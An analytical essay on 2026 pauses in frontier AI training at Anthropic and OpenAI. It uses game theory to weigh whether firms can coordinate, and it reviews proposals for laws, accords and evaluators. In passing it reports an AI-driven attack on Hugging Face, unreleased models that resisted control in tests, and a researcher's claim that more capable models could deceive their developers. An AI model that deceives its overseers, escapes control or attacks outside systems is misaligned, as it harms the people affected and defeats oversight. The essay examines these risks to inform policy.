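OpenAI paused in response to new evidence that its models were dangerous, whereas Anthropic delayed because it applied a stricter standard to evidence it already had. A company that waits for an incident before improving its security may learn too late that a thief has copied its model, and the next model would be more valuable to steal. Delaying the start of a run also avoids having to interrupt it later. No particular event triggered Anthropic's delay, but the company had some warning, since it had reported incidents in July, September and October.

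The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If many were serious, the delay was worthwhile, and the company had been running considerable risks before it. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

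### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Outsiders could not see the original date for Anthropic's pre-training or the work that replaced it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, calls the delay "a pause you cannot see" and complains that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The author accepts that the schedule changed, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic filed that prospectus five weeks before the announcement, which is a reason to consider the announcement less new.

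Even a real six-week pause may delay progress by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. That offers some protection against an outright lie, but little against Anthropic describing an ordinary gap between projects as a pause.

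Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss, but the price is weak evidence of what anyone thought because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The 14-day wait is easier to define than the pre-training delay, but it depends on a distinction that Anthropic draws for itself. During the wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security research but not for research to make models more capable. Some work serves both purposes. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

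The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. At present it would slow development only slightly, adding about 8% if a new generation of models takes six months. It would matter far more if AI shortened that time to a few weeks. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, developers could produce at most about 26 generations a year, however fast the research went. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year.

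Two weeks is a short time to discover a danger. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Astra's cyber rating, and the hacking evaluation ended 22 days after the first alert in June. A 14-day wait would have ended too early in both cases. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

### A game between two developers

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals were also Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A simple game shows that much depends on what each company expects the other to do.

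Two equally strong firms, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The payoffs are invented and combine profit with safety. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to pause, A gets 6 by pausing and 5 by continuing, so it should pause. If A expects B to continue, A gets 1 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it should continue. The same is true for B. The game has two stable outcomes: both pause or both continue. Both firms prefer the first, but neither can safely pause without some confidence that the other will too.

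If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing is better when

6q + 1 × (1 − q) > 5q + 3 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 2/3. Two firms that both want to pause may continue because each gives the other only a 60% chance of pausing.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a pause works only if all five of a firm's rivals join, and each pausing firm's payoff falls to 1 if any rival continues. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to pause for the chance that all five do to reach two thirds.

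Now suppose continuing alone brings a payoff of 7 instead of 5, perhaps because a lead of a few months wins customers who stay for years.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A continues | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A now does better by continuing whether B pauses or continues. Mutual pausing is no longer stable, and two firms that follow their own interests end up with 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 each they would get if both paused. Trust does not help, because A would continue even if it were certain that B would pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the first version an assurance game.

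A penalty of between 1 and 2 units for continuing turns the second game back into an assurance game. If the penalty is above 2 units, pausing is better for a firm whatever the other firm does.

Firms can also keep a pause without a penalty if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose they face the same choice repeatedly, and each pauses until the other breaks the arrangement, then never pauses again. A firm that breaks it gains 1 unit at once (7 instead of 6) but loses 3 units in every later round (3 instead of 6). Keeping the pause is better if the chance of each further round is above 25%. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and a hidden breach could go unpunished for months.

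### Why some firms pause alone

OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic delayed its training in November, both without agreements with their competitors. They did so even though, in both versions of the game, a firm that expects its rival to continue should continue too.

One explanation is that some of the danger falls on the firm itself. A developer whose agents have attacked another company may face lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems if it carries on unchanged. If pausing alone is worth 4 units to that firm instead of 1, it does better by pausing than by continuing alongside its rival, which is worth 3. Farrell (2026) reports in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that California sued OpenAI in November over the risks of its models and called the company a "public nuisance". Lawsuits like this could make careless development more expensive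 for the firm responsible.

A firm has less reason to pause alone when the danger is to others than when it is to the firm itself, because it bears all the loss from the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit. This may be why the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and aimed mainly at internal problems, such as weak security. Those pauses are poor evidence that a company would stop for a year to protect the public.

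RogerDearnaley, a commenter replying to StanislavKrym, used numbers to argue that Anthropic should continue developing AI. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. But OpenAI may believe the same about itself. If each firm gives itself 80% and its rival 60%, neither stops, although they cannot both be right. An outside assessment of their safety work would be more useful than either firm's opinion of itself.

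### Proposals for common limits

OpenAI's account of its September pause fits the first game fairly well. The company published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, describe making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" and say that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared standard could help by making each firm more confident about the others.

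One proposal is that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and what monitoring each threshold requires.

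OpenAI suggests *perplexity* as the main measure. It indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number. OpenAI has begun to publish its own results, even though they are commercially sensitive.

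The attack on Hugging Face shows a limit of this approach. The model mainly responsible was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to customers. It was unusual because it had been trained for persistence and teamwork, which could make a model more dangerous without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity together with other evaluations, and it would have to rely mostly on those other evaluations to detect this kind of danger.

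In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and independent evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access. It would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

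Law is the stronger remedy because it can include a penalty, so it could work in either version of the game. But it takes time, and a national law does not bind developers abroad. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. If American developers waited 90 days for each generation and Chinese developers did not, that lead could be gone after two to four generations. He also supports export controls on chips and talks with China, which would address this problem more directly than rules for American companies.

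The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei counts it as support for steps like his evaluators. Nobody can enforce it, so it cannot supply the penalty that the second game needs. It may help in the first game if audits give each firm reason to trust the others. But the signatories did not promise to pause, so a company could comply with the accord and still continue when its rivals stopped.

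Independent evaluators could do more, since they could see whether a company had really stopped training. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promises but argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators may not need all those secrets to confirm a pause, since they would mainly need to know which computers were running and what they were doing, which is much less than an employee knows.

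Competition law may also discourage rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before major runs of the kind it paused in August. Any company can adopt this practice alone, but the value of a long pause depends much more on whether rivals join.

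### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Some people in power see no need for a general slowdown. President Trump has called the supposed threat to humanity a "hoax", as Farrell notes. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

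The best case against a general slowdown is that the incidents of 2026 were failures of security and supervision at particular companies, which those companies could repair. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Anthropic judged that the unintended actions it described in October had done minimal harm. A general slowdown would postpone medical and other benefits everywhere because of a few firms' mistakes. A company that finds a fault can delay one model, as Meta did, without waiting for anyone else.

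Targeted repairs are often the right response, but the events of early July show the risk of relying on them. OpenAI found a fault, repaired it and restarted its evaluations within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The argument for targeted repairs is also stronger when harm falls on the company or its customers than when it falls on outsiders, who cannot choose a more careful developer.

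Amodei opposes a complete halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that AI can be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. A promise to stop on strong evidence gives outsiders little assurance unless someone has said what that evidence would be.

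Other employees of these companies think the measures are too weak. Farrell summarises a 24 November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources described unreleased models that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some staff wanted training to stop completely, while others thought they could bring the models under control. Some accused executives of being "out of touch" with the danger.

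One researcher argued that models more intelligent than their developers could deceive them, so many existing safety methods would stop working. If so, spending a six-week delay on improving those methods would achieve little. The claim deserves attention because its sources have worked with models the public has not seen. But the sources were anonymous, and their disagreement suggests that the internal evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

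David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI before resigning in October, made a more practical criticism under his own name. He wrote that in more than three years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. thezvi quotes his view that AI companies should run like nuclear power stations, with enough layers of protection that one human error does not lead to disaster. The on-call decision of 27 June was an error that another layer should have caught.

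Robinson also thinks that developers need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that such models behave well when no one is watching. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" defended the company's practice of releasing models gradually and learning from their use. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned this through gradual release. This is a fair defence of earlier releases, whose faults people could find and correct. It is a weaker defence of continuing now, since a developer that already knows of a danger has less need to run the risk again.
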